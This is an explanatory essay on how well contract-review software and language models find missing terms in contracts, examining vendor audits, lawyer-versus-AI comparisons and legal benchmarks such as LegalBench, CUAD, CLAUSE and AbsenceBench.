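Checking invoice numbers means comparing a set of records only with itself. Software can check a contract the same way, by looking for undefined terms, broken cross-references and inconsistent figures. In 2026 the legal software company Spellbook published an audit that suggests how much such checks can find.

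The company Spellbook ran its review software on 3,019 signed contracts that more than 500 public companies had filed with the US securities regulator between 2005 and 2026. *Humans Hallucinate Too. 60% of SEC-Filed Contracts Contain Errors* reports 3,661 issues, about 1.2 per contract, with at least one in 60% of the contracts. Spellbook classed 94 as high-risk, meaning they changed the agreement's meaning in a way that seriously harmed a party. Carolino (2026), in *Analysis of over 3,000 contracts finds 60 percent had drafting errors*, puts the high-risk share of errors at 2.5%.

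Spellbook says it counted only objective drafting mistakes that it could verify from the document alone. Many of these are errors in what a contract says. One loan agreement set the borrowing limit at $1,560,000 in words and $1,750,000 in figures. Others are omissions that can be detected from the text alone. A clause in another loan agreement raised the interest rate on default without stating the higher rate. A set of notes, which are a form of company debt, gave the interest terms for one series twice and none for a second series worth about $1 billion. A reader who knew little about corporate debt could have seen both gaps, but they remained through negotiation and signing.

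The audit therefore supports a limited version of the argument for lists. Software can find gaps that the text points to, and signed contracts contain enough of these to make the search worthwhile. The audit doesn't show what proportion of all errors software can find, because it counted only errors the software found. Spellbook did not say how many of the 3,661 errors were omissions. It also excluded references to schedules that were not part of the filing, so its method would not have caught the missing Schedule 2 in Northgate's draft. It did not look for terms that a statute or the client's circumstances required.

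The headline figure also warrants caution. Spellbook sells the kind of software it tested, and Stevenson (2026) used the finding in *Introducing Proofread* to promote a Spellbook tool that looks for undefined terms, broken cross-references and leftover placeholders. The company calls its numbers a minimum because it ran the software in a cautious mode. But it doesn't report a false alarm rate, and if that rate is high, the true number of errors could be lower than reported. It also counts ambiguities and clauses that "may not work as written" as issues, and lawyers could disagree about those.

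### Writing a second draft and comparing

Redrafting could in principle reveal all the kinds of omission, including a contingency that nobody has listed, because a model works out afresh what this deal needs. The reviewer gives the model the papers that the drafter had, but not the draft, and asks it to write the contract. She or the model then matches the terms of the two documents by meaning, since the wording will differ nearly everywhere. Any term that appears only in the new version is a possible omission, and someone has to decide whether it belongs. For example, if the model includes a mutual waiver of consequential damages out of habit, Alder's lawyer should leave it out.

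In the set model, the second draft replaces the reviewer's own list. On this view, checking for omissions still takes a drafter's knowledge, but an AI model can supply it cheaply. For that to work, the AI model has to draft well, have all the relevant papers, and leave different gaps from the first drafter.

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler version of the procedure on questions with known answers. Eleven models judged whether weaker models had answered correctly. In the ordinary set-up, the judges often approved wrong answers. On MMLU Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, even strong judges scored only about 60% on wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly themselves. They apparently had the knowledge but didn't use it, like the students who gave the absent letters too little weight even with the table of letters in front of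 them.

The researchers then gave each judge its own earlier answer to compare against. How well a model judged now depended much more on whether it had known the answer. They measured this link for 11 models on three sets of questions, using a correlation that controlled for whether the judged answer was right. The correlation was above 0.5 in 22 of the 33 cases, up from none. On MMLU Pro, however, the method beat ordinary judging only for models that could answer more than about half the questions themselves. A judge whose own answer is wrong may mark a correct one as wrong.

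Lin and colleagues did not test contracts, which differ in a way that supports using a second draft as a check. A wrong answer to a multiple-choice question is useless as a reference, but a second draft with several gaps can still contain a term that the first one lacks. Even a weak drafter can therefore help find omissions. However, a comparison that finds none is reassuring only to the extent that the second draft is itself complete.

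*From Regulation to Implementation* (2026) examined how complete such drafts are by having five models write the assessment that the GDPR requires before certain risky uses of personal data. All five reliably covered the risks and the categories of data. Some included the risk that would remain after safeguards, while others left it out, so a draft by a different model could have exposed that gap. But on average the models included the section on compliance mechanisms less than half the time. If omissions in two drafts are independent, both drafts will lack that section more than a quarter of the time, and more often if the models tend to omit the same things. Three of the five were small models, and none was among the strongest now available, so the strongest current models would probably leave out less.

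A second draft from the same model may reveal few omissions in the first. As the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 more context, its score for consistency between runs rose from 0.51 to 0.77. A model with the full file presumably drafts better, but its second draft is also more likely to repeat the first, including any gaps.

Two drafts can also share a gap because they draw on the same papers. *CA-RAG* (2026) examined small models that write compliance documents from sources that a search system retrieves. For a section on passing data to third parties, a standard search often returned general data-sharing policies and left out the legal safeguards. Telling the model which constraints to respect improved the text's structure but could not reliably recover clauses that the sources did not support. Searching specifically for the required safeguards worked better, but somebody again has to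 know which safeguards to search for.

A stronger model could supply many standard safeguards without looking them up, but it would have to be told when Alder's licence expires. If Alder's lawyer leaves the manager's email out of the papers she gives the model, the second draft may well include a go-live date, but that date will be a guess.

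## Who supplied the list of issues when AI tools were compared with lawyers

Companies that sell contract software have been testing it against lawyers since at least 2018, and the software tends to match or beat the lawyers. But in each of the main tests, somebody gave the reviewers a list of what to look for, so they did not need an R′ of their own. The tests are therefore better evidence of how well people and models apply someone else's list than of whether they have the expertise to notice an omission.

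### Thirty issues on a drop-down menu

In February 2018 the Israeli company LawGeex announced that its software had beaten 20 experienced American lawyers at finding issues in five non-disclosure agreements, or NDAs, in which companies promise to keep each other's information secret. LawGeex reported in its press release, *Artificial Intelligence More Accurate Than Lawyers for Reviewing Contracts, New Study Reveals* (2018), that the software was 94% accurate and the lawyers averaged 85%. The software took 26 seconds, compared with an average of 92 minutes for the lawyers.

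Law professors and veteran lawyers drew up a list of 30 issues that might appear in a standard NDA. According to Superlegal, a sister brand of LawGeex, the organisers told participants to set aside what they knew about particular issues and use the definitions provided. Participants marked each issue where it appeared, using a drop-down menu. One of them, Samantha Javier, said in LawGeex's *20 Top Lawyers Beaten by Legal AI* that the test "pointed out issues that NDA agreements generally contain".

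Ken Adams, a specialist in contract drafting, wrote in Adams Drafting's *Automated Review of Contracts* that the lawyers had only their experience and "native wit" to rely on, whereas a careful company would have given them a checklist. If he were right, the 85% would be evidence of what lawyers notice unprompted. But Superlegal's description of the list contradicts him, and the Law Gazette also reported that the lawyers worked from a list of 30 issues.

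Artificial Lawyer's *LawGeex Hits 94% Accuracy in NDA Review vs 85% for Human Lawyers* (2018) explains the scoring. Recall counted only topics that a participant spotted "in the right place". The accuracy figure, called an F-measure or F-score, combines recall with precision:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The result is closer to the lower of the two numbers. A reviewer who marked everything, and so had 100% recall and 50% precision, would score 67%.

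Participants could improve their recall only by marking a place in the contract, which they could not do for a missing term. The issues that commentators named are all things an NDA might contain, such as a ban on soliciting the other side's staff or an exclusion for information in the public domain. Some of the other issues on the list could have been missing terms, but the scoring rule would have been a poor way to test for them.

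A company receiving confidential information faces a risk if the contract contains a ban on soliciting staff or lacks an exclusion for public information. Under LawGeex's rule, a lawyer who found the exclusion would earn credit, while one who noticed that it was missing would apparently have nothing to mark. She could work out the gap by checking which menu items she had not used, but only because the experts had put the exclusion on the menu.

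The test did measure how often lawyers overlook or misclassify clauses that are present, and the results varied widely. The lowest-scoring lawyer averaged 67%. LawGeex reported that the best lawyer matched the software at 94%, but *AI beats average legal mind but not best-performing lawyers*, published by Legal Futures, says the top two each reached 95%. It also reports that one lawyer identified only 55% of the relevant issues in one NDA. The task was therefore far from mechanical, even for experienced lawyers with a list and four hours to work. Some of the lost marks may reflect honest disagreement with the definitions, since the organisers had asked participants to set aside their own understanding.

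Adams's other objections hold up better. He thought the issues were too broad, because a reviewer who reports a ban on soliciting has not said whether it also covers hiring. He also thought the list was incomplete, and gave examples of drafting problems it left out. Nobody taking the test could lose marks for missing a problem the experts had also missed. LawGeex was promoting its own product, but it acknowledged to the Law Gazette that the technology was not meant to be used on its own.

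### A missing term has no location

A later test did allow for missing terms. In *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers*, Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2024) gave ten real procurement contracts to six language models, to junior lawyers and to reviewers at outsourcing companies. The researchers, who worked for the legal software company Onit, took the buyer's side in half of the contracts and the supplier's side in the other half. Each reviewer received a description of the deal and a playbook of standards the contract should meet.

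For each standard, reviewers had to decide whether the contract met it and identify the lines that determined their answer. The majority view of a group of senior lawyers served as the correct answer. If a contract failed a standard because it had nothing on the point, the senior lawyers recorded that explicitly. The models' instructions were to answer "Not met" and leave the location blank if they found no relevant clause.

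Under that instruction, a model could report an omission just by reading the contract accurately. It didn't need to understand why a buyer or supplier would want the missing term, because that expertise was already in the playbook, as we would expect if the reply from lists is right.

| Reviewer | Deciding: precision | Deciding: recall | Deciding: F-score | Locating: precision | Locating: recall | Locating: F-score |
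|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced reviewers | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4-1106 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Junior lawyers | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4-32k | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

GPT-4-1106 and GPT-4-32k are both versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The other four models had lower F-scores than GPT-4-32k on deciding whether an issue existed. All six date from 2023 or earlier, and current models would almost certainly do better.

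Every reviewer in the table had a lower F-score for locating issues than for deciding whether they existed. Absent terms may explain part of the difference, and Martin and colleagues mention that the models found them particularly difficult. Alder's lawyer can point to clause 9 when she objects to the $30,000 liability cap, but when she objects that the draft sets no date for the new system to start working, the correct answer is to leave the location blank. She might reasonably write "clause 4", because the date would fit beside the service levels, and a strict marker would count that as an error.

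The marker also has to decide how to score a location that both the reviewer and the senior lawyers leave blank. Counting it as a match gives the reviewer credit for finding the omission, while excluding it means finding an omission cannot raise the score. Martin and colleagues do not explain which they did, so a location score of 0.69 is hard to interpret as a measure of how well GPT-4 finds omissions.

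Some gaps are a few words missing from a clause that the contract does have. One standard required immediate written notice of a data breach, and the contract obliged each party to "promptly notify" the other if someone misused its confidential information. The senior lawyers ruled that the contract failed the standard because the notice did not have to be in writing. GPT-3.5 repeated the clause without identifying the problem, and Google's PaLM 2 wrongly stated that the contract required written notice. A reviewer could find this gap by comparing the clause with the standard in the playbook, but without the playbook would have had to know that written notice mattered.

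The scores for deciding whether an issue existed are also ambiguous, because it is unclear whether a "positive" means that there was an issue. If it does, GPT-4-1106 missed only 9% of the issues, half as many as the outsourced reviewers. But Martin and colleagues say in their discussion of errors that reviewers, and especially the models, often concluded that there was no issue when there was one. That is hard to reconcile with five of the six models having higher recall than precision.

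The numbers would be consistent with the description if a "positive" was a standard that the contract *met*. GPT-4-1106's precision would then mean that about one in six of its "met" verdicts was wrong, which is the kind of error that leaves an omission in a contract. The published results do not show which reading is correct. They also give no separate score for absent terms, although the senior lawyers' records should have made one possible.

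### Disagreement among senior lawyers

The senior lawyers whose majority view set the standard often disagreed with one another. Martin and colleagues measured agreement with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that compares the variation in individual reviewers' answers with the variation in their combined answers. For k reviewers,

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the reviewers' separate variances / variance of their summed answers)

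Alpha is 1 if all the reviewers give the same answers and about 0 if their answers are unrelated. It was 0.72 for the senior lawyers, 0.77 for the junior lawyers and 1 for the outsourced reviewers. It was 0.92 for everyone together, which the researchers call a very strong consensus. But alpha tends to rise as reviewers are added, so the pooled figure overstates agreement. With three reviewers whose answers vary equally, an alpha of 0.72 corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.46 between pairs.

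These lawyers had the playbook, so someone else had already decided which standards mattered. They disagreed about whether a contract met a written standard, and they would probably have disagreed more if they had also needed to write the list of standards.

A majority vote produces one official answer but does not show that the outvoted lawyers were wrong. Junior lawyers and models still lost marks for agreeing with them, so some of their recorded errors may have been defensible opinions. It would help to know how a typical senior lawyer scored against the majority, since nobody could fairly expect a model to do much better.

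The outsourced reviewers, who all had the same list of issues, agreed perfectly with one another but scored only 0.87 against the senior lawyers. They must therefore all have made the same mistakes, so a second outsourced reviewer would have caught nothing that the first one missed. The agreement would have falsely reassured a client who compared two of their reports.

Lawyers elsewhere have had similar trouble agreeing. Prism Legal, commenting on the LawGeex test, noted that expert lawyers often interpret legal material differently, whereas most clinical trials can measure a treatment against an objective outcome. For *What to Read in a Contract?* (2022), researchers asked three lawyers to rate, from 0 to 5, how important individual contract sentences were to one of the parties. The lawyers were inconsistent with one another and with themselves. The researchers then switched to showing sentences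 in pairs.

The choice of expert can change a model's score considerably. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two experts listed the legal issues in the same 20 court judgments, and their lists agreed closely, with an F-score of 88%. Yet the same answers from a language model included about 60% of one expert's issues and 76% of the other's. The sample was small, and the researchers had asked the model for only the "one or two" main issues, which lowered both percentages.

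Some evidence suggests, however, that lawyers may agree quite easily on the main headings of a required list. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Agree! Consensus Around Contract Risks* (2020) reports a survey from that year in which deal lawyers in different specialties and types of practice prioritized the same four types of clause: indemnities, business terms, limits on liability, and the parties' warranties and promises. The harder questions are which minor points belong on the list and whether a particular clause is good enough, and reviewers are likely to overlook a missing minor point.

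### The 2026 comparisons

LegalOn, which sells contract-review software, published a much larger test. In *LegalOn 2026 Contract Review Benchmark*, Melli (2026), the company's vice president of AI, compared its product with 11 general AI models in 3,282 pairs of reviews. Every system received the same 21 guidelines, each setting out what a certain type of contract must contain or allow. No lawyers took part as reviewers. Another language model judged which review in each pair was better, without being told which system had written it.

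LegalOn's product ranked first on all 21 guidelines. Its Elo score was 87 points above the next best model's, which under the usual Elo formula means winning about 62% of comparisons against it. But a win only means that the judge preferred one review to the other. Both reviews could have found the same omission or missed it.

Melli lists "absence checks" among five common ways that general models fail, and says the models are unreliable at confirming that something required is missing. The benchmark gives no separate score for absence checks, but some of its examples are informative. One guideline required a patient-records agreement, of the kind Alder needs from Northgate, to acknowledge that the records remain the clinic's property. Melli reports that models often treated clauses about keeping the records secure as if they settled who owned the records. On that guideline, the judge preferred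 LegalOn's review to the best general model's in 72% of comparisons.

If Melli is right about the cause, even a reviewer with a list can miss an omission when the agreement contains related text. A reviewer checking for a clause on who owns patient records would easily notice it was missing if the agreement never mentioned the records. But if the agreement has four pages on their encryption, storage and return, the reviewer may assume it also covers ownership somewhere.

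The general models had a harder task than LegalOn's product. They received the whole contract and all the guidelines at once, while LegalOn's software, which is built on the same kind of model, ran a separate check for each guideline. LegalOn presents this as its product's advantage, and it may well be one. A customer could also give a general model one guideline at a time, but the benchmark did not test that, so its results are better evidence for checking guidelines separately than for buying LegalOn's product.

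One of Melli's examples also shows how easily a list can serve the wrong client. The guideline requires a commercial lease to let the tenant transfer it without the landlord's consent. Melli then warns that a mistaken review could leave "your tenant" with that right. The warning would suit a landlord but the guideline would suit a tenant, so a reviewer who applied the guideline perfectly for a landlord would make the contract worse.

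LegalOn's chief executive, Daniel Lewis, promoted the benchmark in a sponsored article, *What Legal AI Benchmarks Reveal That Model Names Don't*. He argued that contracts often fall short of a legal standard because they leave something out. Contracts can fail several of the guidelines this way, but in each case LegalOn had told the models what the contract should say.

Ivo, another seller of contract-review software, did include a lawyer in its April 2026 test. According to its *Contract Review Comparison*, Ivo's product and Anthropic's Claude for Word each reviewed 19 contracts, as did an attorney with eight years' experience at a large American firm. Three other attorneys scored the results from 1 to 10 without knowing who had produced them. The attorney averaged 4.56, Ivo 4.52 and Claude 3.50. The attorney took about 32 minutes per contract and Ivo less than three.

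Ivo's press release (2026) described the benchmark as "independent, third-party" but also quoted the company's chief executive as saying "We designed this benchmark". Ivo then used the result to launch a new version of its product. Artificial Lawyer's *Claude For Word Is Weak, Suggests Ivo* (2026) noted that none of the scores looked impressive and that a company in Ivo's position would naturally want Claude to do badly. The attorney's near-tie with Ivo also depends on one person's work.

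The overall score included issue spotting as well as the precision of the edits, the formatting, the comments and the choice between fallback positions. For issue spotting, the judges asked whether a reviewer had found all the issues "within the scope of the playbook" and whether it had raised any that might not apply. A reviewer who noticed that Alder's contract needed a date before 30 June would get no credit for issue spotting unless the playbook covered dates.

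Ivo's playbooks did cover some omissions. Under one, a contract should always address governing law. Another required certain terms in a data-processing agreement whenever California's consumer privacy law (the CCPA) applied. In two of the edited contracts that Ivo published, the reviewers added a whole section of these terms. Both sections begin "To the extent the CCPA applies", so neither reviewer had to decide whether it did. Ivo presented the pair as examples of formatting, and the published evaluations cover the bold type, alignment and section numbers but give no separate credit for noticing that the section was missing.

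After the test, Ivo told Artificial Lawyer that playbooks are a good starting point but do not supply a lawyer's judgement about what to apply and when to be flexible. It had therefore rebuilt its product to also consult earlier signed contracts and the context of the deal. Because these sources are outside the draft, they might reveal omissions that no general playbook covers, but the published scores do not show whether they did.

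### Reviewing without a list

No published comparison appears to have given lawyers and AI tools a contract without a list of issues and then scored missing terms separately. Vals AI graded the tools and lawyers it tested against criteria fixed in advance, and none of its seven tasks was an open-ended search for omissions. LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) describes a study in which participants drafted contracts rather than reviewing them. Specialised legal AI tools gave explicit warnings in 83% of their outputs for high-risk scenarios, and the lawyers gave none.

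The closest experiment on models used a vocabulary task, not a legal one. For *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), researchers asked models to correct 240 lists of acceptable answers. Some lists had two wrong words added, and others had two correct words removed. They told the models that a list might need words deleted or added, but not which words belonged.

The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, caught 71% of the wrong words and restored 10% of the missing ones. A model twice that size caught 86% and restored 15%. A model with 72 billion parameters restored 37.5%, but it also proposed an average of 5.46 unsupported additions to each list that had nothing missing. A lawyer reviewing a contract could likewise ask for every clause she can think of, but the other side would soon stop taking her requests seriously.

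The models tested were versions of Qwen2.5, an older family of open models, and the strongest current models would probably do better. A word list also lacks the cross-references and customary order that help a reader notice a gap in a contract. The experiment is still useful because, unlike the contract studies, it scored the two kinds of error separately. A single combined score would have hidden that the 14-billion-parameter model could do one job well but could hardly do the other.

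Research on medical notes suggests why a list helps so much. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), models checked whether AI-written notes had left out anything from a consultation. Rewording the instructions or taking a vote among several answers did not make the models reliable at noticing omissions. Listing the facts in the transcript and requiring a separate verdict on whether each was in the note did help. Most of the improvement came from requiring the verdicts and acting on them, and less from the list itself.

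That finding may also matter for how lawyers use checklists. LawGeex's participants marked the issues they found and could leave the rest of the list unmarked, whereas Onit's models had to answer "Met" or "Not met" for every standard. If the medical result carries over, Onit's format should be much better at exposing omissions, even with an identical list. The medical software could also draw its list from a full transcript, an advantage Alder's lawyer lacks.

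## Whether legal AI benchmarks test for absent terms

Most tests of legal AI don't compare models with lawyers. Researchers run a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with agreed answers, and count how many it gets right. In several legal benchmarks, the right answer is often that a contract lacks a particular term. A high score on these questions doesn't necessarily show that a model can find omissions, because the question usually names the term and the model doesn't have to produce its own list of what the contract should contain.

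### Issue spotting in LegalBench

*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) contains 162 tasks from 36 sources, and lawyers wrote many of the tasks. They cover six kinds of legal reasoning. Four are steps in a common American account of how lawyers analyse a problem: spotting the issue, recalling the rule, applying it to the facts and reaching a conclusion. The other two are interpreting legal text and understanding how legal arguments work.

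Issue spotting sounds the most like noticing an omission. A lawyer reading a client's letter may draw on her own list of possible issues and think of a tax problem that the client never mentioned. Guha and colleagues recognise that lawyers sometimes have to infer the issue and sometimes are given it. In their worked example, the issue comes with the facts, because a court wants to know which state is a company's principal place of business.

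LegalBench's issue-spotting tasks also give the model the issue to look for along with the facts. Hazy Research's *Task organization*, a guide to the benchmark, defines issue spotting as deciding whether facts raise "a particular set of legal questions", implicate an area of law or matter to a specific party. In Hazy Research's *learned_hands_torts*, for example, the model reads a post from someone with a legal question and answers yes or no to whether it is about trouble with another person or an animal, such as a car accident or a dog bite. The group's *learned_hands_consumer* uses the same format for money, insurance, contracts and taxes.

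A model could get full marks on both tasks without being able to identify, unprompted, the legal problems a post raises. The posts that should get a "no" are also fairly easy to rule out, because they are a random selection from other topics. They make up half the posts in the consumer task, so a program that always answered "yes" would score 50%.

The rule-recall tasks come closer to making a model write a list, since it has to state a rule from memory. One sample question is "Where in the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure are notice requirements described?" A model that answered Rule 5 got no credit, because the main provision is Rule 4. But the question still gives the model the topic, while Alder's lawyer has the harder step of thinking of notice at all.

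According to Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 led in October 2026 with 88.56%, and the tenth-place model scored 86.97%. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 82.21%, only about six points below the leader despite two years of rapid progress elsewhere.

A high score on LegalBench does not guarantee good work on longer legal tasks. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on a model developed at Thomson Reuters, gives scores for ten models. The model with the highest LegalBench score, 84.3%, came last on the Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark, with 55.5%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.8% on LegalBench and came first on Harvey's benchmark, with 86.9%. All ten models also scored lower on contract understanding (68.3% to 77.2%) than on LegalBench.

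Scores can be much lower when a model has to work out for itself what a client needs. Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a legal benchmark that includes contract review, tests this, and the best model scores 41.4%. Strict marking also lowers scores. In Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 earned 90.58% with partial credit but 55.29% when an answer had to contain every required element.

### CUAD, ContractNLI and the answer "no related clause"

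Two older collections of contracts include questions whose correct answer is that a term is absent. The Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset, or CUAD, has about 510 commercial contracts. Law students with 70 to 100 hours of training, supervised by experienced lawyers, marked the passages belonging to 41 types of clause. A model receives a contract and a question about one type, such as "Does the contract contain a license granted by one party to its counterparty?" If the contract grants no such license, the correct answer is empty.

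*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that 70% of the answers in CUAD's test set are empty, so an average contract lacks about 29 of the 41 clause types. Hardly any lawyer would count all 29 as omissions. A contract to supply office chairs may not need a licence clause, for example, and CUAD does not record whether a contract *should* have had the missing clause. Experts wrote the list of 41 types in advance, and the model only has to apply it.

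ContractNLI works in much the same way. It has about 607 contracts, mostly non-disclosure agreements, and a fixed set of statements. The model must classify each statement as supported by the contract, contradicted by it or not mentioned in it. For example, a statement might be that the recipient may share confidential information with its consultants. To answer "not mentioned" correctly, the model has to read the whole agreement carefully. But because the statement already mentions consultants, the model doesn't have to raise the subject itself. It also doesn't have to identify that the gap matters much more to a recipient who employs consultants than to the other side.

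Liu and colleagues ran 19 models on CUAD's test set and told them to reply "no related clause" when they found nothing. They measured how often a model gave this reply when the contract did have such a clause, and called these oversights "laziness". The rate was 1.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 30.6% for a compressed version of Qwen3 8B, a small open model.

Anyone using a model to find omissions needs to know about the opposite error, in which the model returns a clause when the contract has none. A reviewer who believes she has found the data-breach clause will stop worrying that it is missing. Liu and colleagues do not list this rate, but their other scores are enough to estimate it. They give F1, the usual F-score, and F2, a version that puts more weight on recall. If P is precision and R is recall, then

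1/P + 1/R = 2/F1

1/P + 4/R = 5/F2

Gemini 2.5 Pro has an F1 of 0.497 and an F2 of 0.604, so its precision is about 38% and its recall about 71%. About 300 of every 1,000 questions have a clause to find, and the model would find about 212 of those clauses in full. For precision of 38%, it must also have returned a clause for about 340 of the 700 questions that have none, or 49%.

| Model | Replied "no related clause" when there was one | Returned a clause when there was none (estimate) |
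|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.1% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.5% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.1% | 20% |
| Qwen3 8B (compressed) | 30.6% | 6% |

The two columns rank these five models in opposite orders. Gemma 3 4B never wrongly replied that there was no clause, apparently because it hardly ever gave that reply. The compressed Qwen model had the worst published rate of the five but was the least likely to return a passage when the clause was missing. The pattern is weaker across all 19 models, and the estimates assume that Liu and colleagues pooled all the questions when they calculated F1 and F2. Some of the wrongly returned passages may also be so plainly irrelevant that a lawyer would dismiss them at once. Still, a low "laziness" rate is a poor reason to choose a model for finding missing terms.

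Still, a low "laziness" rate is a poor reason to choose a model for finding missing terms.

### Planted omissions in CLAUSE

CLAUSE, the benchmark that cited the Perini case, comes closer to testing whether a model can find omissions without a list. Roy Choudhury and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to plant flaws in contracts from CUAD and ContractNLI, producing 7,514 altered contracts with 23,955 flaws. About 19% of the flaws are omissions, and the rest are ambiguities, inconsistencies, misused terminology or bad structure. Each of the five types has an "in-text" version, which conflicts with another part of the contract, and a "legal" version, which conflicts with American law.

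An in-text omission removes something that another clause relies on. In one example from the instructions for checking the flaws, a contract excludes bags from its definition of the product in section 2 but requires their use in section 5. Northgate's draft has the same kind of gap because it refers to a missing Schedule 2. A legal omission removes a protection that the law requires, like the missing health-privacy terms. CLAUSE has no omission like Alder's 30 June deadline, because the models receive no emails or instructions from a client.

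A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then checked every planted flaw and discarded the doubtful ones. It was instructed to reject in-text flaws that "would require legal expertise to identify" and legal flaws that were not obvious or took legal interpretation to see. This makes the answer key cleaner, but it also removes many of the omissions that would best separate an expert reviewer from a careful amateur. Three specialists in language technology, rather than law, reviewed a sample of the remaining flaws and accepted 98.58% of the sample.

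In the simplest task, a model only has to say whether a document contains any discrepancy. Omissions were not always the hardest flaws to detect. On the CUAD contracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash had its highest F-score, 65.4%, on in-text omissions, and the other three models did worst on legal structural flaws. But on the ContractNLI contracts, all four models did worst on legal omissions. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 41.3%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 37.6%, GPT-4o-mini 31.6% and Llama 3.3 9.3%.

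Part of that drop comes from the way the F-score works. If a share p of the documents have a flaw, a program that always says "yes" has a precision of p and a recall of 100%, so its F-score is

2p / (1 + p)

The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that about 49% of the documents in the CUAD omission groups had a planted flaw, compared with about 26% in the ContractNLI group for legal omissions. A model that flagged every document as flawed would therefore have had an F1 score of about 66% on the CUAD groups and 41% on the ContractNLI group. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the four models tested, did no better on either.

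Recall, which does not depend on the share of flawed documents, still suggests that legal omissions were somewhat harder to recognise. In the ContractNLI set, three of the four models had their lowest recall on legal omissions. GPT-4o-mini recognised 66.4% of the documents with a legal omission and at least 69.3% of those with each other kind of flaw.

Another weakness of the yes-or-no task is that it counts the original contracts as clean, although CUAD's contracts come from the same regulator's files in which Spellbook's software reported so many drafting errors. A "yes" answer for an original may sometimes have been right.

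Better evidence comes from a harder task in which the model has to list every flaw in a contract, quote the passage and explain the problem. The instructions define omissions generally but do not name the missing term, so a model has to know what the law requires to find a legal omission. The table gives the share of planted flaws that each model missed when it had no worked example. Each figure is a simple average of four published rates, for the in-text and legal versions in both sets of contracts.

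| Type of flaw | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 81% | 66% | 63% | 71% |
| Misused terminology | 77% | 57% | 50% | 68% |
| Ambiguity | 77% | 54% | 46% | 67% |
| Inconsistency | 73% | 54% | 56% | 62% |
| Bad structure | 63% | 44% | 41% | 53% |

On average, all four models missed omissions more often than any other type of flaw. Some individual rates don't follow this pattern. For instance, GPT-4o-mini missed 86.9% of the legal omissions in the CUAD contracts but 90.4% of the legal ambiguities. The paper's discussion puts Llama's miss rate for legal omissions in the ContractNLI set above 80%, but its table gives 67.7%.

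The scoring may make omissions seem harder to find than they are. A model gets credit for finding a flaw only if the passage it quotes shares at least one sentence with the altered passage. As in Onit's test, a missing term has no definite location, so a model that notices the omission may quote a reasonable passage and still get no credit.

Other results suggest that a lack of legal knowledge was a large part of the problem. For legal flaws, the models also had to name the law that the contract broke, and even the best model did so less than 14% of the time. The models also raised many apparent false alarms. When Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for legal omissions in the CUAD contracts, 85.9% of the passages it flagged matched no planted flaw, though some may have contained errors that were already in the original contracts.

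All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and three were small and cheap even then. The strongest current models would probably miss far fewer of these omissions. The difference between how often models miss omissions and how often they miss other flaws is more interesting than the miss rates, and it is unclear whether that gap has closed.

### AbsenceBench and the comparison itself

A model may fail to report a missing term because it doesn't know that the contract needs the term, or because it knows but doesn't notice that the term is absent. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) isolates the second failure by giving models a complete original and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed. In one version, the model has to list the lines that a student skipped while reciting a poem from memory. The other versions use sequences of numbers and changes to computer code.

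In the set model's terms, the language models were given both R and D and only had to find R \ D. An ordinary file-comparison program would do this perfectly. The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, had an average F-score of 71.2%, and no model scored above 40% on code. Fu and colleagues also ran a reversed test on three of the models, adding lines from Harry Potter instead of removing lines. Those three models scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code.

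Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism a language model uses to compare what it is working on with a "key" for each piece of text it has received. An added line has its own key, but a removed line has none in the copy, so the model has to check each line of the original for a match. When Fu and colleagues put a marker in the copy wherever a line was missing, scores rose by an average of 35.7%, which fits their explanation but doesn't prove it.

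*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* points out that a reviewer can't use the remedy of marking the gap, because only someone who already knew where the gap was could mark it. A review form with a box for every required term probably makes gaps visible in a similar way, since an empty box is easy to see.

The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. That is discouraging for contract review, because a draft is more likely to lack a few terms than half of them.

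There is little newer evidence from the same test. The AbsenceBench site, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still has the 71.2% at the top of its table. For *Croissant Tasks* (2026), researchers had AI agents rebuild the test in two ways and ran Claude Sonnet 4 on both. It scored 23.4% on code in one version and 44.7% in the other, compared with 40% for its predecessor in the original study. Because the two versions' scores differ by 21 points, it is hard to say whether the newer model had improved.

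Research with pictures shows that current models can still have trouble noticing when something is missing. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) removed an essential part from 452 images and asked nine models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, whether the part was visible. On average, the models correctly said no only 50.6% of the time. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, managed 70.1%, and all nine failed on 73 of the images. The models rarely made the opposite mistake of saying that a visible part was missing. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, was right about 99.8% of the unedited images.

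These models may have been more likely to report a missing part as present because they had learned what the object normally has. If the same happens with contracts, a model might report a confidentiality clause that a hosting agreement lacks, because such agreements usually include one. But reading text is a different task from looking at pictures, so the 50.6% is not an estimate for contracts.

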